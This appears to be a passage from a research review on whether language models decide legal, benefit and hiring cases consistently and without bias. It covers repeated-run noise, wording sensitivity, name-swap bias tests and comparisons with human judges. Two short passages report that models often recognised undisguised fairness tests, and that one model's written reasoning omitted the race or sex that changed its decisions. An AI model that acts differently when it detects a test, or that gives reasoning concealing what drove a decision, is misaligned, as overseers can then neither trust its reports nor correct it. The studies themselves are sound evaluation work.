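A model's calculations can vary slightly without changing its decision. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports an October 2026 test in which five commercial models that return probabilities instead of prose were each sent the same 50 questions twice. Four of the models made the same choice both times on every question, and the fifth did so on 96% of them. One of the four, Jev, produced exactly the same numbers only 36% of the time, but the differences were too small to change any of its choices.

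### What voting can and can't fix

Consider a benefit claim that a model grants in 90% of runs. Two runs disagree if one grants the claim and the other refuses it, which has a probability of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. The agency could instead run the model five times and take the majority answer. The chance of at least three grants is 0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1², or about 99%. Voting works much less well when the model is closer to evenly split:

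| Runs that grant the claim | Chance that two runs disagree | Majorities of five that grant it | Chance that two majorities disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 99% | 2% |
| 70% | 42% | 84% | 27% |
| 60% | 48% | 68% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Voting also doesn't remove sensitivity to wording. Suppose the claimant had described the same facts in a clumsier letter, and the model granted the claim in only 30% of runs. The clumsier letter would lower her chances from 90% to 30% with a single run, and from 99% to 16% with a majority vote of five runs. Voting makes the outcome depend even more on how she writes here, because it moves her chances with each letter closer to 0% or 100%.

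Voting also can't correct an answer that most runs get wrong. If the law requires the agency to refuse this claim, a single run is right 10% of the time, and a majority vote of five runs is right only about 1% of the time.

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use a standard formula to separate the two problems:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias here means the average error, whether positive or negative, rather than discrimination. Noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose a claimant is due $1,000 a month, and over many runs the model awards her $900 on average, with a standard deviation of $200. The bias contributes 100² = 10,000 and the noise 200² = 40,000, for a mean squared error of 50,000. If the agency averages five independent runs, the noise term falls to 8,000 and the total to 18,000. More runs would reduce the total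 further, but never below 10,000, because every run has the same bias.

Under the formula, noise is as harmful as bias of the same size, but an agency that checks only its averages will detect only the bias. If it overpays half its claimants by $200 and underpays the other half by $200, its awards have no bias even though every one of them is wrong.

### Tests on legal questions

The largest test of repeated runs, *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025), used 500 US federal appeals that judges had decided by two votes to one. The researchers had OpenAI's o1 condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, with the names changed so that models would be less likely to recognise it. They then asked each of three 2024 models every question 20 times at temperature zero, and called a model unstable on a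 question if its 20 answers did not all name the same winner.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. The researchers also tried o1 on 50 of the questions, at its fixed temperature of 1, and it was unstable on 14.

These percentages overstate how often a litigant would get a different answer by asking again. If 19 of 20 answers favour one side, the question counts as unstable, but two runs would disagree only about 10% of the time. Many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini were of this kind. The cases were also hard by design. A legal expert compared pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them, only differences in the weight given to each argument.

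Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, when chance alone would have produced about 12. An agency therefore can't use one model to find out where another is unreliable. Any two models also differed on the winner in 21% to 30% of comparisons, which could matter for a tool like Learned Hand that combines models from several companies.

Newer models have done much better on an easier question. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5, a 2025 model, a dispute over whether Kansas or Nebraska law should determine the damages for a car accident. They took the case, in eight versions, from an earlier experiment on human judges and ran each version 25 times. In all 200 runs, even at temperature 1, GPT-5 reached the outcome that the experiment's designers considered legally correct. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did the same, and both models have since been surpassed.

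This is good evidence that current models can be very stable when the materials point to one answer, but much weaker evidence about close cases. To learn whether the problem Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found persists, someone would need to run a current model on their 500 published questions.

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested more recent models on contracts in September 2026. Each model answered 30 questions 12 times, under four slightly different set-ups. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all 12 times on 25 of the questions. It was right on 21 of those and wrong on the other four, which an agency that measured only consistency would have counted as successes.

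### The same facts in different words

Some judges have asked chatbots what ordinary people mean by a word. Judge Kevin Newsom of a US federal appeals court asked about "landscaping" in a dispute over whether an insurance policy covered a contractor who had installed a trampoline. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested whether such answers change when the question is reworded. They gave 15 models 138 short insurance scenarios and asked in nine ways whether the policy covered the loss. One version offered "yes or no", another "no or yes", and another asked whether the model agreed that the person was covered. All nine versions led to the same conclusion in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.

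This test was very demanding, and some of its phrasings would confuse people too, such as asking whether one disagrees that somebody is not covered. Most of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text, and the strongest, GPT-4, dates from 2023. GPT-4 reached the same conclusion on at least eight of the nine phrasings in about half the scenarios. Still, a judge who asks only one version of the question won't know whether another would have produced the opposite answer.

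*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, November 2026) is closer to real decisions. Priest took 1,000 complaints by American consumers about financial companies and told language models to rewrite each one in 36 styles while keeping every fact. The styles imitated writers of different ages, places, education and social status. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini then decided whether the company should pay money, do something else, or do nothing.

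GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 6.3% of the time. Both rates look low partly because the models seldom awarded money. GPT-4o-mini awarded it in 8.6% of cases, and if it had chosen those cases at random, two versions would have got different decisions about 16% of the time. The share of complaints that got money in some styles but not in others was higher, at 15% with GPT-4o-mini and 23% with GPT-5-mini.

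The rewrites sometimes changed the facts. Two other language models checked a sample for changes that could affect the remedy, and one flagged 3.3% of the rewrites while the other flagged 11.7%. But when Priest excluded the flagged rewrites, GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate in that sample fell only from 5.0% to 4.7%. Some of the disagreement was also variation between runs. When GPT-4o-mini received the same texts again on a later day, at temperature zero, it chose a different remedy for 2.8% of them.

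One possible remedy is to rewrite every complaint in a standard style before the model decides. Priest tried this with three standard styles and a majority vote, and GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate fell from 4.1% to 3.6%, a drop that could be due to chance. This makes sense because standardising a complaint is itself a rewording, and the result can still depend on the original wording.

A model's answers can vary even when the text is identical, so researchers have to account for that variation to measure the effect of wording alone. *JudgeSense* (2026) did this for 25 models that graded other text rather than deciding legal cases. Rewording the request reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on a task with ordered grades and by at most 0.057 on the others. If this carries over to hiring, a score from 0 to 5 like Eightfold's may be more sensitive to wording than a yes-or-no answer.

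The comparison can also show that an apparent effect of wording or order is mostly noise. In the contract test, asking Gemini 3.5 Flash for a different number of answers changed 7 of 90 answers, and asking for the answers in another order changed 5. Repeating a request unchanged produced 6 and 9 disagreements out of 90.

### The claim that models are too consistent

Zhang and Xu (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*. They argue that language models are highly consistent, and that this is partly why judges, lawyers and the public are reluctant to accept them in court.

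Zhang and Xu reviewed surveys and reports from 2023 to 2025 and did not run any model twice on the same case. Their evidence includes Posner and Saran's war-crimes experiment, in which GPT-4o tended to follow precedent whether or not the defendant was sympathetic. Zhang and Xu therefore use "consistency" to mean something close to formalism, whereas Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measured whether identical text leads to the same outcome.

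A model that takes a formalist approach can still give different answers to the same case if the legal rule doesn't determine the outcome. In one of the 500 appeals, the models had to decide whether a restriction on commercial speech was "no more extensive than is necessary" to serve the state's interest. All three models applied this test in every run, but each found that the restriction passed in some runs and failed in others.

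The surveys do show reluctance. In one, 96% of respondents thought that having AI represent clients in court "goes too far". But people could object to AI in that particular role whatever they believe about its consistency. To test the theory, researchers could tell some people that a model always gives the same answer to the same case and others that it sometimes doesn't, then compare how willing each group is to accept its rulings.

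### How much human judges vary

Asylum decisions in the United States are a well-known example of variation between judges. Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, found that the outcome of a claim depended heavily on which official happened to hear it. The judge's gender, the judge's previous career and whether the applicant had a lawyer were all strongly associated with the chance of winning.

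In *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), TRAC, a nonprofit that analyses US government records, still found very wide gaps between judges in the same city. Over six years, one San Francisco judge granted asylum in 97.1% of cases and another in 4.8%. In New York City, the rates ranged from 92.4% to 2.6%. If the two San Francisco judges had decided the same cases at these rates, they would have disagreed on at least 92% of them.

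The two judges didn't decide the same cases, however. Some judges hear more applicants who are detained, have no lawyer or come from countries whose nationals rarely win. These two judges are also the extremes of a large court, and a typical pair would differ much less.

The car accident experiment avoids these problems because 61 US federal judges had earlier decided the same eight versions of the case. Judges who received identical papers were unanimous on only two of the eight. The published results imply that two judges with the same version would have disagreed about 30% of the time on average, whereas two runs of GPT-5 on the same version never disagreed. The 30% figure is rough because each version went to only about eight judges, and they had just 50 minutes and no law clerks. Still, the comparison suggests that people may vary much more than a recent model on routine legal questions.

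High consistency isn't always a good sign, since a court that refused everyone would be perfectly consistent. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that by June 2026, immigration judges were granting asylum in only 5.5% of cases. Two judges who each grant 5.5% of the same cases can disagree on at most 11% of them, so the outcome probably depends less on which judge hears the case than it used to. That doesn't help an applicant with a strong claim if most judges would refuse it.

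### When the supplier changes the model

Human judges also change over time. TRAC followed 130 immigration judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them refused a larger share of claims in 2026 than in 2021, and the increase averaged 33 percentage points.

A supplier could cause a shift of this size in a day by replacing its model, with no change in the law or the staff. Posner and Saran ran the car accident case on several OpenAI models. GPT-4o followed the law in 90% of runs, the later GPT-4.1 in 50%, and GPT-5 in 100%.

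The drop with GPT-4.1 came entirely from the cases set in Wyoming. In half the versions, the court sat in Wyoming, where judges must apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other half, it sat in South Dakota, where the designers expected judges to apply the law of the state where both people lived. GPT-4.1 used the South Dakota approach every time, so it got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong. GPT-4o had followed the Wyoming rule in at least 90% of runs. If a Wyoming court had switched from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, nearly all its outcomes in cases like this would have reversed. Repeated runs of GPT-4.1 would not have revealed the problem, because its answers did not vary between runs.

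Most updates probably improve accuracy, but even an update that leaves accuracy unchanged can change who wins. Two versions of Nevada's unemployment appeals tool could both meet the contract's 90% accuracy requirement and still produce different outcomes in up to 20% of appeals, if their errors fell on different appeals. A claimant who lost the day before an update might have won the day after, and she couldn't learn this from her file.

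An agency can catch much of this by running a few hundred old cases through both versions before it switches, and having staff examine every case in which the outcome differs. It can also record in each case file which version was used, so that it can find the affected people if a fault is discovered later. Keeping the old model avoids the problem only while the supplier still offers it. The Home Office's asylum summaries reportedly still come from GPT-4o, so this year's summaries should be comparable with last year's, but asylum seekers don't benefit from two years of improvements in accuracy.

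## Whether irrelevant traits change the outcome

Language models sometimes change a decision when someone rewords the file. Random changes hurt different people each time, but changes that depend on race, sex or age keep hurting the same people, even when few decisions change overall.

The standard way to detect whether an irrelevant trait affects a model's decision is the counterfactual test, in which a researcher changes only that trait in a file and compares the outcomes. Social scientists have long tested employers, landlords and lenders this way, usually by sending them matched applications under different names. A single pair proves little because the model might give different answers even on the same file, so researchers run hundreds or thousands of pairs and check whether the differences tend to go in one direction.

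A model's decisions can stay the same when only the sex on a résumé is changed, and the model can still invite men and women at different rates. Suppose a screening model rejects everyone with a career gap of more than two years and invites half of the rest. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 10% of the men and 20% of the women have such a gap, the model invites 450 men and 400 women. Changing the sex on any one résumé would not change the result. The difference comes from the rule about gaps, and whether that rule is fair depends on whether a gap predicts how well someone would do the job. Conversely, a model that marks women down can still invite equal shares of men and women if the women who apply are better qualified.

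### Seventy hypothetical decisions

Tamkin and colleagues applied this test to their hypothetical decisions. They had a language model list 96 topics and write a one-paragraph question for each, with blanks for the person's age, race and gender. Each question was phrased so that "yes" was the good outcome. The researchers discarded 26 unsuitable questions and filled in the other 70 with every combination of nine ages (20 to 100), three genders and five races, which gave 9,450 versions. In a second set, they replaced the stated race and gender with names that suggest them, such as Jalen Washington.

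They then measured how strongly Claude 2.0 leaned towards "yes". If p is the probability of "yes" as a share of "yes" and "no" together, the discrimination score for a group is roughly

score = ln(p_group / (1 − p_group)) − ln(p_baseline / (1 − p_baseline))

where the baseline is a 60-year-old white man. A score of zero means that the trait makes no difference. A score of +1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%, but a 95% chance only to 98%. The logarithms let the researchers compare doubtful cases with easy ones, in which the probability has little room to move.

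Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group over white men, and it disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race were much smaller when only a name suggested the person's race, and the effect for Black names could have been due to chance. The result on age is harder to interpret because some of the 70 questions were about military enlistment and organ transplants, and being 90 may be a legitimate reason to refuse either.

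Adding a few sentences to the prompt removed most of the effect. One version told Claude that the profile showed protected characteristics only because of a technical quirk, and that it had to decide as if it could not see them. With the best instructions, the average score fell to about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance to 54%. The decisions otherwise stayed close to the original ones, with a correlation of about 0.92. This was encouraging, but each case was only a paragraph long, and the model is now more than three years old.

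### Prison sentences in China

For *LLMs on Trial* (2025), Hu, Xue and colleagues used real cases instead. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and varied 65 traits, or "labels", which had 161 possible values between them. Changing one value at a time produced 177,100 versions. Some labels describe the defendant or the victim, such as sex, ethnicity, wealth and sexual orientation. Others concern procedure, such as the judge's age, the level of the court and whether the court broadcast the trial online. The team left out cases in which the law makes a label relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. Each model played the judge and returned a sentence, which the researchers assessed in three ways:

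- Inconsistency is the share of judgments in which changing a label changes the sentence at all.
- Bias is a shift in one direction. The researchers compared versions of the same judgment and estimated by what percentage each label lengthened or shortened the sentence.
- Imbalanced inaccuracy means that the model's sentences are further from the real judge's for one group than for another.

Suppose a woman and a man were each sentenced to 36 months. A model that predicts 30 months for the woman and 42 for the man is biased but equally accurate for both, since each prediction is off by six months. A model that predicts 36 for the woman and 48 for the man is biased and also less accurate for the man.

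At temperature zero, changing a label changed the sentence in more than 15% of judgments, on average across 15 models (the paper also gives a figure of about 18%). This probably overstates the effect of the labels, because identical text can produce different answers even at temperature zero. Such random changes affect the bias measure less because they have no consistent direction, and 14 of the 15 models showed significant bias on that measure. The team tested 96 label values on each model, so about five would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. A model counted as biased only if it had clearly more significant results than chance would produce. Fourteen models also showed imbalanced inaccuracy.

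Models affected by the defendant's sex generally gave women shorter sentences, and those affected by household registration tended to give longer sentences to defendants registered in rural areas. Both patterns match earlier research on human decisions. The models whose sentences were closest to the real ones also tended to be more biased, perhaps because they had learned the courts' biases as well as the law.

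The count of 14 shows that bias was widespread among these models, but not how many months it added to sentences. The models were also inaccurate, missing the real sentence by 65 months on average. Most were small or mid-sized and did not reason at length before answering, so the results are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would behave. But the newer models in the sample were no less biased than the older ones, so progress alone may not fix the problem.

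### Custody in the Czech Republic

A smaller study reports a much larger gap, but there is reason to doubt that result. In *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026), Harašta, Vašina and colleagues asked four models from 2024 and 2025 how a divorced couple should share time with their children under Czech law. The parents were Adam and Eve in one version, and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other. The researchers gave one parent one of nine problems, such as heavy drinking or violence, and ran each combination 20 times.

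The better comparison for Eve is with Parent2, who has her file without her name. Comparing her with Adam would be misleading because she took parental leave and earns less than he does. The table gives the average share of the children's time that each model awarded to the parent with the problem.

| Model | Adam | Parent1 | Eve | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31% | 33% | 35% | 32% |
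| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 32% | 49% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 27% | 33% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 38% | 39% | 41% | 42% |

Only Claude Haiku 4.5 stands out, and its detailed results are strange. When Eve had repeatedly hurt the children, it gave her 67% of the parenting time, compared with 3% when the same parent was called Parent2. When she had been violent towards her partner, it gave her 68%, compared with 30% for Parent2. The 68% is close to what the other parent should have received, which could happen if Claude listed Adam's share first and the software recorded it as Eve's. This would be hard to check now because the researchers generally didn't keep the full replies. They also ran no significance tests and call the results preliminary. Someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the results.

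### Who gets the interview

Researchers have tested hiring the most, and the results conflict partly because the models have changed. For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real American job postings. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively White in the other. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, invited applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Similarly, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men, while most later models favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

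These prompts had much less detail than an employer's would, and adding detail can widen the gap. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told every model not to discriminate. With simple prompts, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash treated Black and White candidates almost equally. When the researchers added Meta's name, a location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, all three favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

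The researchers tried four versions of the instruction not to discriminate. The gaps reached 12 points when averaged over all four versions and 15 points with some single versions. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gap remained after the researchers deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's text, although those phrases had seemed a likely cause. The researchers also examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision with the candidate's race or sex. Its written reasoning never mentioned either trait, so a recruiter reading it would not have noticed their effect.

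Newer models have done better on a simpler test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026), Vohra and Ravikiran tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models. The models judged job applications, loan files and emergency patients by rating them, ranking them or answering yes or no. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after a correction for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between groups was 0.2 points, and the margin of error rules out a gap much larger than half a point. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic trait did.

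The models ranked four identical applications under different names equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases, so the researchers also hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. The models then volunteered that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time, and there was still no significant gap.

This study is the best evidence here that recent models treat names nearly equally, but its prompts were short and had no company descriptions. It also used only 12 basic profiles in each field, and the models mostly ran with reasoning switched off, so we can't tell from it whether the gaps Karvonen and Marks found have disappeared.

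A model that favours women for interviews may still suggest paying them less. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions in every set-up, but those versions also used wording such as "technical lead" where the female ones had "people manager". With identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models tested in the role of an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of the four in the role of a senior expert. Much of the original gap came from the wording, which is a reason to be careful with studies that change several things at once.

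### Preference for a model's own writing

The tool an applicant writes with shouldn't matter either. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models became common. They had various models write a new opening summary for each, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the person's. After they adjusted for measurable features of the writing, the five larger models chose their own summaries 67 to 82 percentage points more often than the person's. GPT-4o's gap of 82 points means it would choose its own summary 91% of the time and the person's 9%.

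In simulations, candidates who used the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The effect is probably smaller in real hiring, because the direct comparisons included only the two summaries, the part of a résumé where style matters most relative to facts.

A November 2026 follow-up on newer models, *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues), supports this. Eleven models wrote cover letters, and nine of them scored the results. When the scoring model could also see the CV, the strongest preference any model showed for its own letters was only about 0.2 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed none.

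Applicants could still lose out by choosing the wrong tool. In the worst case, the stronger candidates used a small free model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About two of the 25 stronger candidates then lost their places because of the difference in tools. Even when everyone used the same tool, adding the letters displaced about two. But models wrote every letter in this study, so it doesn't show what happens to applicants who write their own, the group that did worst in the earlier experiment.

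An applicant's opinion of AI can also change the outcome. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026), most models ranked résumés that expressed scepticism about AI below otherwise matched ones, even though the sceptical versions were professional and constructive.

### Small gaps among many applicants

American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb. They treat it as a warning sign of discrimination if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. A model that shortlists for interview 30% of one group and 27% of another would pass, because 27/30 = 0.90. But if a million people apply, half from each group, the second group gets 135,000 interviews, 15,000 fewer than the first.

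A ratio can also fail when fewer people are affected. Shortlisting rates of 3% and 2% give a ratio of 0.67, although the second group loses only 5,000 interviews. An employer should therefore look at both the ratio and the number of people affected.

The four-fifths rule also compares groups' results without checking whether similar applicants were treated alike. In the first example, some or all of the 15,000 might have lost out for legitimate reasons if the two groups had different qualifications. But if the applications were identical apart from the name, all 15,000 lost an interview because of the name. The largest racial gap among the 14 models that Gao and colleagues tested was 3.01 points, about the same as the gap in this example.

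### Comparison with human employers

People discriminate too, so a biased model might still be an improvement. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries, which found widespread racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring, with little change over time. In one American experiment, researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, and a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues put the gap within the same employer at 1.6 points. Most recent models had smaller gaps than this in the simpler tests, often in the other direction, but the 12-point gap in the realistic test was much larger.

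These numbers are not directly comparable because employers and models accept different shares of applicants. In a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, about 9.7% of applications with White names got a callback, against 6.5% with Black names. That 3.2-point gap meant a third fewer callbacks for applications with Black names. If a model accepted 56% of White applicants, as the newer models roughly did in the September test, the same gap would mean only 6% fewer acceptances for Black applicants.

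A fair comparison would give recruiters and the model the same applications for the same jobs, and have both choose the same number of people. Researchers should disguise the test from both. The employers in the field experiments were unaware that they were being tested, but models can often detect a test that isn't disguised. If recruiters will review the model's ranking, the comparison should be between recruiters with and without the model, since they might correct its bias or add their own.

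The comparison should also cover more than race and sex. According to an analysis that Keita and colleagues cite, human employers discriminate against older and disabled candidates at least as much as against ethnic minorities. The recent hiring tests mostly leave out age and disability, so a model could look fairer than people simply because nobody tested it for those biases.

### What reduces the effect

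The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. This worked on Claude 2.0's one-paragraph cases, but the gaps in the realistic hiring test appeared even though every prompt included such an instruction. Similar instructions had mixed success against self-preference. When Xu and colleagues told models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written a summary, Llama 3.3's preference for its own writing fell from 79 points to 30, but GPT-4o's fell only from 82 to 61.

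They also tried a majority vote among the main model and two very small ones that had little self-preference. This cut GPT-4o's gap to 30 points. Replacing the two small models with coin flips would have halved the gap to 41, so part of the improvement may have come from added randomness, which would also make the vote less likely to pick the better candidate.

Employers can also remove names, but other details may still reveal an applicant's race or sex. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a university alumni group to anonymous résumés, either at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or at Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates. Removing names also makes bias harder to detect, unless the employer records applicants' race and sex separately from what it gives the model.

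The most thorough method changes the model's internal calculations. As a model reads text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation vector. Karvonen and Marks edited these vectors as follows:

1. They ran the model on texts about people of two races and averaged the activation vectors for each.
2. They took the difference between the two averages and rescaled it to get a direction, u, that tracks race.
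3. They found the midpoint, b, between the two groups along that direction.
4. For each new résumé, they moved every activation vector, v, to the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

For example, if a vector measures 5 along the race direction and the midpoint is 2, the method subtracts 3 in that direction and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. It makes the same adjustment for sex.

In four open-weight models, the method reduced gaps of up to 11 points to below 2.5. It also shrank the gap between the college groups, which suggests that the models had been inferring race from the college. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The researchers tested the method only on gaps between Black and White candidates and between men and women. It also requires access to the model's internals, so employers can't use it with GPT or Claude.

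Such an employer can still run the counterfactual test on its own past applications, using the same prompt, job description and company text it uses in practice. If changing the name changes the decision in 5% of pairs, the employer needs about 4,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point gap.

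## Whether language models judge better or worse than people

Consistent decisions that treat everyone alike can still be wrong. To compare a model's judgment with a person's, researchers need to give both the same case and have a standard for a good decision. Posner and Saran have twice given language models a case that US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment, but finding a standard has proved harder.

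### A war-crimes appeal

The appeal in *Judge AI* comes from an experiment that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn published in 2016. Thirty-one US federal judges each played an appeals judge at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A lower court had convicted a senior officer of aiding and abetting war crimes because he had supported an army that committed them. The main question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his support towards the crimes.

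The experiment varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received an earlier ruling that specific direction was unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction, and others received one that it was necessary, which favoured overturning it. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Spamann and Klöhn treated these differences in character as legally irrelevant. They later gave the same case to 91 law students.

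Posner and Saran ran each of the four combinations 25 times on GPT-4o. The trial judgment alone was about 164,000 words, more than the model could read at once, so it worked from its own summaries of the longest documents. The table gives the share of decisions that upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences the paper reports.

| Precedent favours | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
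|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Overturning | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |
| Overturning | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |

GPT-4o and the judges differed significantly in only one of the four versions, which had a sympathetic defendant and a precedent for conviction. The published figures imply that just ten judges decided that version, and four of them upheld the conviction.

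Formalism means deciding a case by the stated rule or precedent alone, without regard to sympathy or the fairness of the result. Legal realists hold that judges also respond to policy, morality and their own sense of justice, and many realists think judges should. Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o and the students were formalists and the judges were realists.

Posner and Saran also write that GPT-4o applied precedent correctly, which seems generous because it still upheld the conviction in about three-quarters of runs when the precedent favoured overturning it. They suspect a bias towards rejecting appeals, since most real appeals fail. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so neither the model nor the judges made a clear legal error by departing from it.

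The written reasons fit the formalist label better. GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for the judges. It never mentioned policy, while the students mentioned it in 63% of theirs. None of the judges mentioned sympathy, although it apparently influenced them. Three judges wrote reasons that supported the opposite of the verdict they had entered, which GPT-4o never did in 100 runs. But the judges had only an hour for a very large file, and they would probably make fewer such mistakes at work.

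Posner and Saran consider whether GPT-4o might be a better judge than the professionals. They reject this because it decided like the students, and few people think students would judge better than professionals. This argument is weak because students mostly lack experience of running trials and assessing witnesses, and the experiment tested neither. Students may read a precedent as well as judges do.

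### Attempts to make the model judge like a judge

Posner and Saran then tried to get GPT-4o to decide as the judges had. They told it that real judges consider sympathy and that it should too. GPT-4o acknowledged Horvat's remorse but dismissed it as irrelevant. Its decisions also stopped depending on the precedent, which the instruction had not asked for. When they asked how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, it answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth.

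Posner and Saran also gave GPT-4o *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 article by Lon Fuller in which five fictional judges with different philosophies decide whether trapped cavers who ate a companion are guilty of murder. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would uphold Horvat's conviction, two would overturn it and one would be unable to decide. But when they told the model to adopt each philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time. When adopting the realist's philosophy, it used policy arguments to defend the precedent.

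Whether the defendant was sympathetic affected GPT-4o's decisions only when the researchers asked it to assess the lower court's ruling as a legal scholar. They describe this as a step towards human judging, but they also report that the model was more likely to endorse the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, the opposite of what the judges did.

Their main explanation is that models learn how judges write, which differs from how judges decide. Judicial opinions present the outcome as the product of the law, and many textbooks describe judging the same way. Formalism would then be an unintended result of training on these texts. Developers may have reinforced it by training models to respect the rule of law. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

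When Posner and Saran repeated the appeal with six other models, only GPT-4.1 decided more like the judges than the students. The newest model, Gemini 3 Pro, differed from the judges by about 59 percentage points on average across the four versions, while a model that followed the precedent in every run would differ by about 58. Gemini 3 Pro was probably much more formalist than GPT-4o, and more formalist than the students. This may be partly because Gemini 3 Pro could read the documents in full.

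### A rule, a standard and a cap on damages

*Silicon Formalism* uses a more ordinary case, the car accident case that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered as expected in every run. The injured passenger had suffered $750,000 of harm such as pain and disfigurement. Nebraska law would let her recover all of it, while Kansas law would cap such damages at $250,000.

The experiment compared a rule with a standard. Wyoming's rule applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota's standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experiment's designers took to be the state where both people lived. By this measure, the 61 judges followed the law 52% of the time.

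| Judges who followed the law | When it required the cap | When it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming rule | 3 of 5 | 7 of 8 |
| South Dakota standard | 6 of 23 | 16 of 25 |

The judges seem to have disliked the cap, though the groups are too small to be sure. Sympathy had an effect in the war-crimes appeal, but here the judges did not favour the more likeable party, even though the experiment varied details as stark as whether someone was a paramedic or a drug dealer.

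The gap between 52% and 100% probably exaggerates how badly the judges did. Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one right answer, since it tells judges to weigh several connections to each state. Under the clearer Wyoming rule, 10 of 13 judges followed the law. Two of the other three openly used a public policy exception to avoid the cap.

Some of the South Dakota judges, however, got the law wrong. The law depends on where the parties lived when the accident happened, but 14 of the 26 judges who departed from the expected answer relied on where the parties lived afterwards. This mistake was about as common among judges who ended up applying the cap as among those who avoided it, so it looks more like confusion than an excuse to reach a fairer result. GPT-4o often made the same mistake, but GPT-5 did not.

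### The Polish exam

Models did much worse when they had to write a full judgment. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model, on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Unlike the human candidates, the models could search statutes and past rulings.

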